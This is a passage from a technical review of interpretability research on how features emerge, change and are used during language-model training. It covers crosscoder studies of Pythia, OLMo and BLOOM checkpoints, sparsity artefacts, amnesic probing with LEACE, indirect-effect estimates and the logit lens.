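As with probes, when the feature emerges depends on the threshold. If a norm above 0.3 counts as presence, the feature emerges between steps 512 and 1,000, peaks at step 8,000 and then decays, but is still present at the last checkpoint. With a threshold of 0.5, it emerges between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and is gone by the last checkpoint.

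The norm also depends on the size of the hidden states, which can change during training. If all hidden states double in length while their directions stay the same, every norm roughly doubles. Lindsey and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling each layer's hidden states before fitting.

### Thirty-two checkpoints of Pythia

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025; ICLR 2026), Ge, Shu and colleagues used crosscoders to follow features through the training of Pythia 160M and 6.9B. They chose 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000, and trained the crosscoders on activations from a middle layer of each model, using 800 million tokens. Their largest dictionaries had 98,304 features for Pythia 160M and 32,768 for Pythia 6.9B.

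They replaced the basic design's ReLU with a gate that sets an activation to zero at a checkpoint unless the activation times the decoder norm at that checkpoint exceeds a learned threshold. A feature can therefore be off at one checkpoint and on at another for the same token. They also replaced the L1 penalty with the tanh of this same product, which levels off at 1, so very strong activations are penalized little more than moderate ones. They added another penalty on features that are active very often. With this design, absent features keep small positive norms instead of reaching zero.

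At each checkpoint, the shared dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an autoencoder trained on that checkpoint alone with the same settings, and with about as many active features.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random network at step 0. Their norms dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then declined gradually. The others, which Ge and colleagues call emergent features, began to form at around step 1,000 (the previous checkpoint is at step 512) and peaked at various later steps. Some of these formed abruptly and others gradually.

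In the first two layers of the smaller model, most features were present from the start of training. Ge and colleagues connect this with evidence that early layers mostly represent single tokens. The finding also fits the high scores of probes on untrained networks.

Most emergent features lasted. Ge and colleagues counted the checkpoints at which each feature's norm was above 0.3, and most features met this threshold at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Eleven checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a feature that first appears at that step can be present at no more than 21 checkpoints, or 66%. If such a feature is present at more than 60% of all checkpoints, it is missing from at most one of those 21.

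This result differs greatly from that of Stecher and colleagues, who found only 51 persistent features in Pythia 160M. Refitting separate autoencoders breaks up some feature histories, while a crosscoder favours long ones, because an entry that helps reconstruct activations at many checkpoints lowers the loss more than one that helps at only a few. The studies also used different layers and definitions of persistence. The true rate of turnover probably lies between the two results.

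### Did the features turn at step 1,000?

Ge and colleagues also compared each emergent feature's decoder directions at different checkpoints. A feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly perpendicular to its direction afterward. After step 1,000, features turned more slowly, and their final directions still resembled the ones they had soon after that step.

The sharp turn may show only that an emergent feature had no settled direction before it formed. The feature's norm is near zero before step 1,000, so its decoder vector has little effect on the reconstruction, and its direction could be mostly noise. Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The starting weights can't explain the turn, since Ge and colleagues began with the same decoder vectors at every checkpoint, which would make the directions more alike. Features that already had large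 norms at step 0 would provide a better test of whether the network turned existing directions.

The evidence for the slower turning afterwards is stronger, because the norms are large by then. Xu et al. and Müller-Eberstein et al. found similar late movement with other methods.

### Simpler features before more complex ones

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Ge and colleagues used fixed rules to identify three types of feature. A previous-token feature responds to whatever follows a particular token. The preceding token had to be the same in more than 80% of the feature's 20 most active text samples, while the active tokens had to vary. An induction feature responds, for example, to the second "Harry" in a text that has already contained "Harry Potter", and helps predict "Potter". The rule required it to stay inactive on the first "Harry". A context-sensitive feature is active on many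 tokens within a specific kind of passage.

Previous-token features emerged first, between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction and context-sensitive features mostly emerged between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because earlier research had found that induction depends on parts of the network that carry information about the preceding token. To continue a repeated pair that begins with "Harry", for example, the model has to identify the token that followed the first "Harry".

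The evidence for a general trend from simple to complex features is weaker. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 use text samples to score the complexity of 100 random emergent features from 1 (a single word or token) to 5 (diverse contexts with a common theme). The scores had a correlation of 0.309 (p = 0.002) with the step at which each feature's norm peaked, so peak time accounts for about 10% of their variation. With 100 features, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0.12 to 0.48. The trend is probably real but too weak to be much use for predicting when a particular feature will peak. A feature can also peak long after it first appears, so this is not a direct test of whether complex features emerge later.

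### How features contributed to verb agreement

To connect features with behaviour, Ge and colleagues estimated how much each one helped Pythia 160M choose the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". They compared the sentence with a version in which the singular and plural forms were swapped. Their basic estimate is

attribution = (activation in the original − activation in the altered sentence) × ∂m/∂f

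Here *m* is the readout's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, and ∂m/∂f is the rate at which *m* changes with the feature's activation. If the activation falls from 2 to 0.5 between the sentences and the rate is 0.4, the attribution is 0.6. Since the rate may vary between those values, Ge and colleagues averaged it over ten points.

Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the phrase between subject and verb or the end of that phrase. Three of these later features each contributed most to predicting the correct verb at different points in training.

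Ge and colleagues ranked features by their average attribution over all checkpoints. Removing a few dozen of the top-ranked features was generally enough to disrupt performance, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to recover it. The exception was a task in which the model must work out who received something ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"). Removing the top features hurt performance on this task, but keeping only those features did not restore it.

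### Two proposed phases of learning

The model's loss falls quickly during the first 1,000 steps, when few new features form. Ge and colleagues propose that the model is learning simple word statistics in this period, such as how often each token occurs and how often it follows each other token. They measured how far the model's predictions were from these two sets of frequencies. Both differences nearly disappeared early in training, when the loss had fallen to about the level a model could reach using these frequencies alone. They call this period the statistical learning phase, and the later period, when new features appear, the feature learning phase.

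They also measured how much of the hidden-state space the features occupy. The dimensionality of feature *i* at one checkpoint is

D*ᵢ* = ‖d*ᵢ*‖² / Σ*ⱼ* (d̂*ᵢ* · d*ⱼ*)²

where d̂*ᵢ* is d*ᵢ* scaled to length 1 and the sum includes the feature itself. For each feature in the triangle, D is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.67. The three add up to 2, the number of dimensions available. If all three pointed the same way, the total would be only 1. In both models, the total fell and then rose around the turning point. With the largest dictionary for Pythia 160M, it ended at about 70% of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues think the network compresses the features it started with to make room for new ones.

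This measure uses the same decoder vectors as the norm curves, so it isn't independent evidence that features emerge at step 1,000. The frequency results are independent because they come from the model's predictions, but they show only that the model learned word statistics early. It could have been learning something else at the same time. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' probe scores on BERT rose most steeply before the equivalent of Pythia step 1,000. The models and training tasks differ, but this suggests that more than word statistics may develop before step 1,000.

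### Checking the norms with probes

Ge and colleagues trained linear probes to test whether the decoder norm measures a feature's presence at a checkpoint. For each feature in a 6,144-feature dictionary, they trained a probe at each checkpoint on 100 million tokens to predict from that checkpoint's hidden state whether the crosscoder feature was active on a token. If the feature is strongly present at a checkpoint, the probe's error should be low.

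The correlation between a feature's norm and its probe error averaged −0.867 across features, with a standard deviation of 0.153. This is good evidence that the norms carry information about the hidden states at each checkpoint, so the curves are unlikely to be mainly a by-product of the penalty.

However, the probes' labels came from the crosscoder itself, which computes its activations from the hidden states of all 32 checkpoints. Each probe therefore has to predict a label that depends partly on its own input. More importantly, the check can't show that the feature corresponds to a concept. Suppose the crosscoder has merged plural nouns and dates into one feature. The norm and the probe's accuracy will still be strongly correlated if both rise when the network learns to separate that mixture from everything else. The check can also miss errors in timing, because two curves can rise a few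 checkpoints apart and still be strongly correlated.

### Features that only look new

Most of what is known about crosscoder artefacts comes from comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues fitted a crosscoder with one million features to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. The features fell into three clear groups by decoder norm. Most were shared by both models, and between four and five thousand were specific to each. Most of the model-specific features had no obvious meaning, which is a reason not to assume that those specific to the fine-tuned model were concepts it had learned in fine-tuning.

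Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many such features are not specific to one model at all. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using this relative norm:

Δ = ½ [1 + (n*chat* − n*base*) / max(n*chat*, n*base*)]

Equal norms give 0.5, and a base norm of zero gives 1. Minder and colleagues called a feature chat-only if its value was at least 0.9.

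The L1 penalty can produce false chat-only features in two ways. In complete shrinkage, the feature is present in the base model but weak, so the penalty pushes its base norm to zero, as with *s* = 0.1 above. In latent decoupling, the base model has the concept at full strength, but the crosscoder reconstructs it there with different features. Suppose a concept is active at strength 1 in both models. One shared feature with norms 1 and 1 has a penalty of 2λ. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with norm 1, have the same total penalty, so the L1 penalty doesn't discourage this split. The split would look like one concept lost and another gained.

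To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues multiplied each chat-only feature's activations by its chat decoder direction, then found the scaling factor β that made the result best fit the base model's hidden states. They did the same for the chat model and divided the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. They then repeated the fit separately on the part of the hidden states that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, where a high ratio indicates shrinkage, and on the part that it did reconstruct, where a high ratio indicates decoupling. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the L1 crosscoder failed this test.

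To fix this, they used BatchTopK, which applies the TopK rule to a whole batch of inputs at once and has no penalty that directly shrinks norms. It also discourages splitting a shared concept into two features, because both would count toward the limit on active features. Most chat-only features from this crosscoder passed the test, and many had clear meanings, such as a user stating something false or asking the model about its feelings.

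Minder and colleagues confirmed the difference by adding features' chat contributions to the base model's hidden states and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. For the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, adding the upper half brought predictions near the start of a response 50% closer to the chat model's, compared with 6% for the lower half. In the L1 crosscoder, features with high relative norms did no better than the others. In both crosscoders, though, the part of the hidden states that the features failed to reconstruct held at least as much information about chat behaviour over whole responses as the features did.

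These errors could also affect norm curves from training. Ge and colleagues used a tanh penalty, which is almost the same as L1 for small values. A feature that is weak at an early checkpoint may therefore get a norm near zero, which would make its emergence look later and more sudden than it was. Their penalty is also summed over checkpoints, so splitting a feature's history between two dictionary entries is penalized no more than keeping it in one. The dictionary's limited size is the main constraint on such splitting.

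A small dictionary can also make model-exclusive features hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. They reproduced this on synthetic data with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024 entries, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 entries. They reason that a shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive feature has to cover more inputs to get an entry. When they forced about 10,000 of 250,000 entries to be shared and gave those entries a much lower penalty, most exclusive features became interpretable. By the same reasoning, a feature that exists at only a few training checkpoints may be left out in favor of longer-lived ones, or be combined with other short-lived features in one entry.

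### When a concept's inputs change

Sharing activations across checkpoints works well when a concept's direction changes but the inputs that activate it stay the same. It works less well when the range of inputs changes, as with Xu and colleagues' feature for "firm", which at first responded to every use of the word and later mainly to companies. A basic crosscoder computes one activation for "hold firm" and uses it at every checkpoint, so the feature either adds an error at late checkpoints by being active or leaves out part of the reconstruction at early ones by being inactive.

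Ge and colleagues' gate helps only a little, because it switches off whatever is weak, regardless of meaning. The crosscoder is therefore likely either to learn a compromise between the broad and narrow meanings or to use two features, one for all uses of "firm", whose norm decays, and one for companies, whose norm rises. In the second case, the norm curves would show one feature disappearing and another appearing, where Xu and colleagues saw a single feature narrowing. Minder and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in fine-tuning, where their method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active on different inputs.

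Ge and colleagues found real cases of such splitting. Three features in their largest dictionary responded to long passages of repeated text, but each appeared abruptly, lasted for a different period of training, and abruptly disappeared. When they looked for similar features in dictionaries of different sizes, almost exactly one was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000, but larger dictionaries had more of these features in total. The network kept some version of the concept throughout, while the number of features that appeared and disappeared depended on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

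Ge and colleagues describe this as rare and mostly limited to features that are active very often. They suggest that each new version responds to slightly different inputs. If so, the split reflects a real refinement. But splitting especially affects the dates of induction features, since the three split features contributed to the induction task. An induction feature that emerges at step 50,000 may have replaced an earlier one, so its norm curve can't be used to date when the model learned to continue repeated text.

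### Features that fade when a network forgets

In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to study how a network loses old skills when it learns new ones. They trained an image model on five tasks in sequence, each with two image classes, and fitted a crosscoder to the checkpoints saved after each task. Accuracy on a task could fall because its features' norms had shrunk, because the features overlapped more, or because they had changed direction while the part of the model that reads them stayed the same.

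Overlap stayed fairly stable, but norms mostly fell after the model moved on to new tasks. To test whether turning caused the drop in accuracy, Masip and colleagues built new classifiers from the features' current decoder directions. Accuracy recovered for the first task but hardly at all for the others, so fading seems to have been the main cause. They call the study preliminary and have not tested how much the results depend on variability in the crosscoder.

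### The cost of more checkpoints

Each checkpoint needs its own encoder and decoder vectors, so memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Ge and colleagues' largest crosscoder for Pythia 160M has 98,304 features and covers 32 checkpoints, with 768 numbers per hidden state. This requires about 4.8 billion weights, roughly 30 times as many as the model itself has. A crosscoder for all 154 checkpoints would have about 23 billion. The researchers also have to run the text through each of the 32 checkpoints, so a dataset of 800 million tokens means processing 25.6 billion tokens in total.

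Training separate autoencoders doesn't necessarily take much less computation than training one crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues, who compared layers instead of checkpoints, found that a crosscoder needs as much computation as a set of separate autoencoders, each with as many features as the crosscoder. With large computing budgets, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as much to reach the same loss. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) keeps each crosscoder small by training it on only two or three checkpoints at a time.

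Most researchers therefore have to choose which checkpoints to include. Ge and colleagues chose closely spaced checkpoints for the period when most features begin to form, but the later ones are much further apart, with none between steps 34,000 and 47,000. A feature that emerged and faded within that gap would not appear in the crosscoder.

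## Testing whether the model uses a tracked feature

A high probe score or a large decoder norm doesn't show that later layers use the information. Researchers usually test for use by ablating the probe direction or dictionary feature. In BERT, for example, a linear probe on the hidden states can tell with 86% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information lowers BERT's word-prediction accuracy by less than one percentage point.

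### Removing an attribute from the hidden state

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed this test for attributes that a probe can find. They trained a linear probe on BERT's hidden states and then removed the direction it had found. For a direction w of length 1, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − (w · h) w

If h is (2, −1) and w is (1, 0), h′ is (0, −1), which has no component along w. A new probe may still predict the attribute from another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained another probe on the altered hidden states, removed its direction, and repeated this until a probe was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common class. They then passed the altered hidden states to BERT's output layer and counted how often BERT still predicted the masked word.

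Removing almost anything from a hidden state does some harm, so a useful baseline is the harm from removing the same number of random directions. Removing coarse part of speech (12 classes) took out 240 directions and lowered BERT's accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing 240 random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. BERT therefore relies on part of speech or on something correlated with it. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

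As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the output layer the correct part of speech and retrained it. Accuracy rose to 66.5%. They take such a recovery as evidence that the missing attribute accounts for the damage. But 66.5% is higher than BERT's original accuracy, so the labels also supplied information that BERT never had, which may have made up for unrelated damage.

Probe accuracy had no detectable relation to the size of the damage across the six attributes tested, though six are too few to rule out a relation.

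### Removing fewer directions

BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions, and removing an attribute through repeated probing can eliminate most of them. When Elazar and colleagues tested grammatical dependencies, accuracy fell to 4.7% whether they removed the attribute or random directions, so the test could not show whether BERT uses that attribute.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, which is the difference between that class's average hidden state and the average of all the other classes. The table gives BERT's accuracy on masked words, which was 57.0% before any removal. The first number in each cell is the accuracy after removing the attribute, and the second is the accuracy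 after removing random directions.

| Attribute removed | Repeated probes | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 17.0 / 9.2 | 44.6 / 56.7 | 48.2 / 56.5 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.9 / 4.7 | 34.2 / 56.7 | 37.6 / 56.6 |
| Coarse part of speech | 33.3 / 54.3 | 48.6 / 56.9 | 50.4 / 56.7 |

In the first two rows, removing random directions did more damage than removing the attribute when repeated probes were used. With the other methods, removing random directions did almost no damage, so the drop from removing the attribute is much better evidence that BERT uses it. That drop is also smaller than with repeated probes, which had exaggerated how much BERT depends on coarse part of speech.

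Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can beat guessing from class frequencies if, and only if, every class has the same average hidden state. This is because a linear probe's average score for a class is the score it gives to the class's average hidden state. Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible. In one test on BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, while repeated probing removed 360. The method also affected where BERT seemed to use part of speech. Removing this information did the most harm at layer 11 with LEACE, but at layer 6 with repeated probing.

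These experiments all used finished models. To track how much a model uses an attribute during training, a researcher would have to find and remove the attribute's directions again at each checkpoint, because the directions change. She should also report each checkpoint's accuracy before the removal, because a checkpoint that predicts 10% of words correctly can't lose more than 10 percentage points, however heavily it relies on the attribute.

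### The indirect effect of a dictionary feature

For a dictionary feature, the equivalent test is to set its activation to zero. *Crosscoding Through Time*, by Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025; ACL 2026), applies it to subject–verb agreement. After "The octopi", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Its error on a sentence is

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb)

and the indirect effect of a feature is

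IE = m(with the feature set to zero) − m(original)

Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.1, so m is −1.79. Without a feature for plural nouns, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, and m is −0.69. The indirect effect is 1.10. A positive value means the feature helped the model choose the right verb.

Measuring this exactly takes an extra run of the model for every feature. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes two faster estimates. The simpler one, like Ge and colleagues' basic estimate, multiplies the change in activation by the gradient ∂m/∂f. It fails if the effect levels off. Suppose m falls from 0 to −2 as a feature's activation rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at −2. At an activation of 4, the gradient is zero, so the estimate is also zero, although removing the feature would raise m by 2.

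Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient, as Ge and colleagues did, here between zero and the actual activation *a*:

IE ≈ (0 − *a*) × average of ∂m/∂f at 0, 0.1*a*, 0.2*a*, …, 0.9*a*

In the example, the gradient is −2 at the first three points (0, 0.4 and 0.8) and zero at the other seven. The average is −0.6, so the estimate is 2.4, much closer to the true value of 2. In Pythia 70M, Marks and colleagues found that the simpler estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients did much better.

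### Choosing the checkpoints

Bayazit and colleagues studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters. They chose checkpoints by looking for sudden changes in accuracy on agreement tests or in the cosine similarity between different checkpoints' middle-layer hidden states.

In Pythia, accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. It improved earlier on irregular plurals than on sentences with a distracting clause between subject and verb. Bayazit and colleagues chose Pythia checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, which are roughly steps 64, 500, 2,000 and 143,000. For OLMo they chose 2, 4, 33 and 3,048 billion tokens, and for BLOOM 0.55, 6, 55 and 341 billion.

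They then trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and on the last three checkpoints of each model. Training each crosscoder took 400 million tokens of text and 6 to 12 hours on one processor.

### The relative indirect effect

To compare a feature's importance across checkpoints, they divide the size of its indirect effect at each checkpoint by the total:

RelIE*ₜ* = |IE*ₜ*| / Σ*ₛ* |IE*ₛ*|

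Suppose a feature has indirect effects of 0.1, 3.4 and 1.5 at three checkpoints. Dividing each by their total, 5.0, gives relative indirect effects of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. A feature in Pythia that responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers", has exactly these relative effects at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Grammatical agreement hardly depended on this feature at the first checkpoint, depended on it most at the second, and still depended on it somewhat at the last.

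Bayazit and colleagues took the ten features with the largest indirect effects at each checkpoint and described them by reading the texts that activated them most. These are some of Pythia's:

| The feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
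| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

They conclude that the model first relies on particular words and word pieces, and later on grammatical categories.

The loss of word-piece features in Pythia is clear enough, but the full lists of features don't firmly establish a general move towards grammar. Of the nine features specific to Pythia's last checkpoint, three respond to names and two to line breaks, and the annotators couldn't describe what one responds to. In OLMo, a feature for nouns formed from verbs mattered only at the earliest of the three checkpoints, the reverse of what happened in Pythia. Three of the seven features specific to OLMo's last checkpoint respond to line breaks.

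The evidence that features keep changing after accuracy levels off is stronger. Of the 100 features with the largest effects in Pythia, many mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but others mattered almost only at one of these points, even though accuracy was about the same at both. The hidden states also kept changing, which Bayazit and colleagues measured without a crosscoder. Agreement tests are easy for a trained model, so a flat score on them is little evidence of what else the model is learning.

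### Features shared between languages

Bayazit and colleagues tested whether the multilingual model BLOOM came to use the same features for grammatical agreement across languages. After 6 billion training tokens, some important features worked only in English, including one for main verbs. A feature for the concept of a boss ("chief", "jefe", "chefe") worked in five languages and was important at both 6 and 55 billion tokens. They conclude that separate features for each language merge into shared ones.

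The crosscoder can't show a merger directly. An English feature that expanded to include French would probably look like an old feature fading and a new one appearing, as with the narrowing feature for "firm". There are also early exceptions, such as a feature for plural nouns that responded in six languages and mattered mainly at 6 billion tokens.

They also counted how many of the ten most important features each pair of languages shared. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap dipped at 55 billion tokens and was clearly higher by 341 billion, although accuracy had already levelled off. They attribute this to shared grammar and a shared script. The annotations only weakly support the grammar explanation. At least seven features specific to the last checkpoint are on both the English and French lists, but two respond to punctuation or brackets, and the annotators could not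 describe the other five.

Hindi and Arabic had less in common with the other languages. Hindi's most important features responded to its own possessive markers and verb endings, and most of the important features it shared with other languages responded to punctuation. Bayazit and colleagues note that agreement is more complex in Hindi and Arabic (a Hindi verb can agree with its object) and that BLOOM was trained on less text in them. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, since Arabic made up 5% of the sampled text, nearly as much as Portuguese at 6%. Only 2% was Hindi, about 8 million tokens of the crosscoder's training data, so the crosscoder may have missed shared features that BLOOM has.

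### How far to trust the ratio

Dividing by the total discards the size of the effects. Indirect effects of 0.01, 0.34 and 0.15 give the same ratios as 0.1, 3.4 and 1.5, though they are ten times smaller. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so a feature that helped at one checkpoint and did equal harm at the next would score 0.5 at both. Bayazit and colleagues also set average effects below 0.1 to zero. If they did this before dividing, a feature whose effect grew from 0.09 to 0.11 between two checkpoints would see its ratio jump from 0 to 1. Publishing the signed effects beside the ratios would solve all three problems.

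They checked the estimates against real ablation by removing the top ten features one at a time and comparing the damage between pairs of checkpoints. The rank correlation between this comparison and the relative indirect effect averaged 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo. For the relative decoder norm, it was 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo, and it fell as low as 0.32 in one test on Pythia's two earliest checkpoints. A norm curve is therefore a poor substitute for a test of use, at least early in training. The check covers only features that already had large estimated effects, so it can't reveal important features whose effects the gradients underestimated.

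The choice of checkpoints affects the labels. Bayazit and colleagues label the feature for plural nouns for people as specific to the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens. If they had compared only the last two checkpoints, its score at 286 billion would have been 0.30 / 0.98, or 0.31, which counts as shared under their rule for pairs. The feature's peak also may not be at 4 billion, since there is no checkpoint between 4 billion and 286 billion.

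Retraining the crosscoder can also change when a feature appears to matter. The crosscoder trained on the checkpoints at 1 and 4 billion tokens also has a feature for plural nouns that refer to groups of people, but it matters only at 1 billion. In the three-checkpoint crosscoder, the similar feature hardly matters until 4 billion. Each crosscoder may have divided the concept among several features differently, in which case neither feature alone shows how the concept developed.

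The reconstruction was also worse at later checkpoints. Replacing Pythia's hidden states with the three-checkpoint crosscoder's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. Part of this difference arises because the early model predicts badly even with its own hidden states. But the crosscoder may also be missing more of what the finished model uses, and the ratios cover only the features it found.

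Bayazit and colleagues wrote the feature descriptions themselves and acknowledge that this is subjective, but they hid the relative indirect effects during annotation so that the annotators could not fit a description to a feature's timing. For languages that none of them spoke natively, they used translators and had at least one native speaker check the results.

### When other features compensate

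Suppose features A and B both signal a plural subject, and either is enough for the model to choose "are". Removing only one has no effect because the other is still there, so both indirect effects are zero, even though removing both makes the model fail. Integrated gradients also give zero, since they vary one feature while the other stays active.

This can distort a history of training. If only A exists at an early checkpoint, removing it does great harm, but once B has formed, removing A does none. A's relative indirect effect falls from 1 to 0, as if the model had stopped using it, even though A does the same work as before. Removing B alone never has an effect, so B would not appear among the top ten features.

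Removing features in groups can reveal effects that removing them one at a time misses. If removing features A and B together does more harm than the sum of their separate effects, each was compensating for the loss of the other. Stecher and colleagues likewise saw large differences between kinds of features only when they removed whole groups at once. It is hard to know which features to group, since testing every pair among 16,384 features would take about 134 million ablations.

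Later layers can also recover an attribute that was removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words unmasked, probes could still predict it from the layers above, and their accuracy was only 6 to 13 points below normal. The method removes only information that a linear probe can read, so later layers may rebuild the attribute from what is left. A small effect of removing an attribute at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't need it.

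Belrose and colleagues prevented this kind of repair by erasing part-of-speech information at every layer in turn. In Pythia 6.9B, the prediction loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte, compared with 0.66 when they erased random directions. But predicting each token from its overall frequency alone gives a loss of only 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do at least that well, so the erasure must also have disrupted other computations.

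## Information that is present before the output shows it

Accuracy tests and indirect effects both depend on a model's output scores, and therefore on its readout, which also changes during training. When a model begins to answer correctly, the cause may be a change in its hidden states, its readout, or both.

*Learning to Read Out* tries to separate these causes. It calls information *available* when a linear probe can decode it from the last hidden state, and *natively expressed* when the model's own readout scores the right answer above a particular wrong one.

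### Two hidden states and two readouts

The readout has one row of numbers, w, for each token in the vocabulary, and the token's score (its logit) is h · w. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δ(h · w) = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

where h and w on the right are the earlier values. The first term is the effect of the new hidden state under the old row. The second is the effect of the new row on the old hidden state, and the third appears only if both have changed.

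Suppose the hidden state is (0.2, 1) after a plural subject and (0.2, −1) after a singular one. The model picks "are" over "is" when the dot product of the hidden state and the difference between their rows in the output matrix ("are" minus "is") is positive.

| "Are" row minus "is" row | Plural subject | Singular subject | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early readout: (1, 0) | 0.2, picks "are" | 0.2, picks "are" | 50% |
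| Later readout: (0, 1) | 1, picks "are" | −1, picks "is" | 100% |

A probe along the second axis is right every time at both checkpoints. The information about grammatical number was therefore present at the first checkpoint, although the model's answers would suggest that it learned number between the checkpoints. Because the hidden states stay the same, the second term accounts for the whole change in score (+0.8 for the plural and −1.2 for the singular). If the plural state had also grown to (0.2, 2), its score would have risen by 1.8, with 0.8 from the second term and 1 from the third, which depends on the changes in both the hidden state and the readout.

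### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the readout to earlier layers too. nostalgebraist (2020) introduced it in *interpreting GPT*, multiplying GPT-2's hidden states after each layer by the readout to see which token scored highest. After "GPT-3, an aut", the highest-scoring token at one layer completed the word as "autoreceptor", while at later layers it completed the word as "autoregressive". nostalgebraist warned that the lens reveals only some of the information in a hidden state. A network could rotate its hidden states at every layer without losing information, but the lens would then produce nonsense.

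Researchers also use the logit lens to study training. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens. When they prompted it to translate single words, it often copied them at first. At around 11 billion tokens, it began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations. They used the lens to compare the scores of the copied word and the translation at each layer and checkpoint. Both the layer scores and the point at which translation began depend on a readout that was still changing during training.

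Another option is to fit a correction for each layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues did this in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), after finding that the plain lens worked badly on BLOOM and some other models and favoured certain tokens. But a fitted lens depends on the text used to fit it. In *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), He, Shen and colleagues fitted the same type of lens once to English text and once to Chinese text. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, while lenses refitted on the same language differed on at most 10% of prompts. Fitting a new lens at every checkpoint would therefore add another source of variation to the curve.

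### Subject number at step 512

He and colleagues instead compared probes with the model's own readout on the same hidden states. Their simplest test has 320 prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". They took the hidden state at the end of each prompt and tested each probe on subject nouns absent from its training examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing scores 50. The "best other readout" is the best readout from any other checkpoint except the final one.

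| Model and test | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, simple agreement | 60 | 93 | 50 | 49 | 100 |
| Pythia 6.9B, varied second noun | 43 | 95 | 49 | 48 | 90 |
| Pythia 6.9B, "herself" or "himself" | 60 | 63 | 48 | 48 | 90 |
| Pythia 1B, simple agreement | 45 | 97 | 50 | 49 | 100 |
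| Pythia 1B, varied second noun | 53 | 98 | 48 | 48 | 93 |
| Pythia 1B, relative clause | 56 | 100 | 22 | 39 | 55 |

At step 512, the probes nearly always classified the subject correctly as singular or plural, while the models' own answers were at chance. In the simple test, the second noun is always singular, so a probe could succeed by detecting any plural noun in the prompt. The second test includes plural second nouns, and the two nouns differ in number in about half its prompts. The probe's 95% accuracy on the second test is therefore better evidence that the hidden state encodes the subject's number.

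The relative-clause result is harder to interpret. In "The author that admires the senators", the verb "admires" is also singular, so the probe may be detecting the verb's number instead of the subject's. The model's own readout scored 22%, far below chance, so its scores varied with the subject's number but in the wrong direction. Low native expression therefore doesn't always mean that the information has no effect on the readout.

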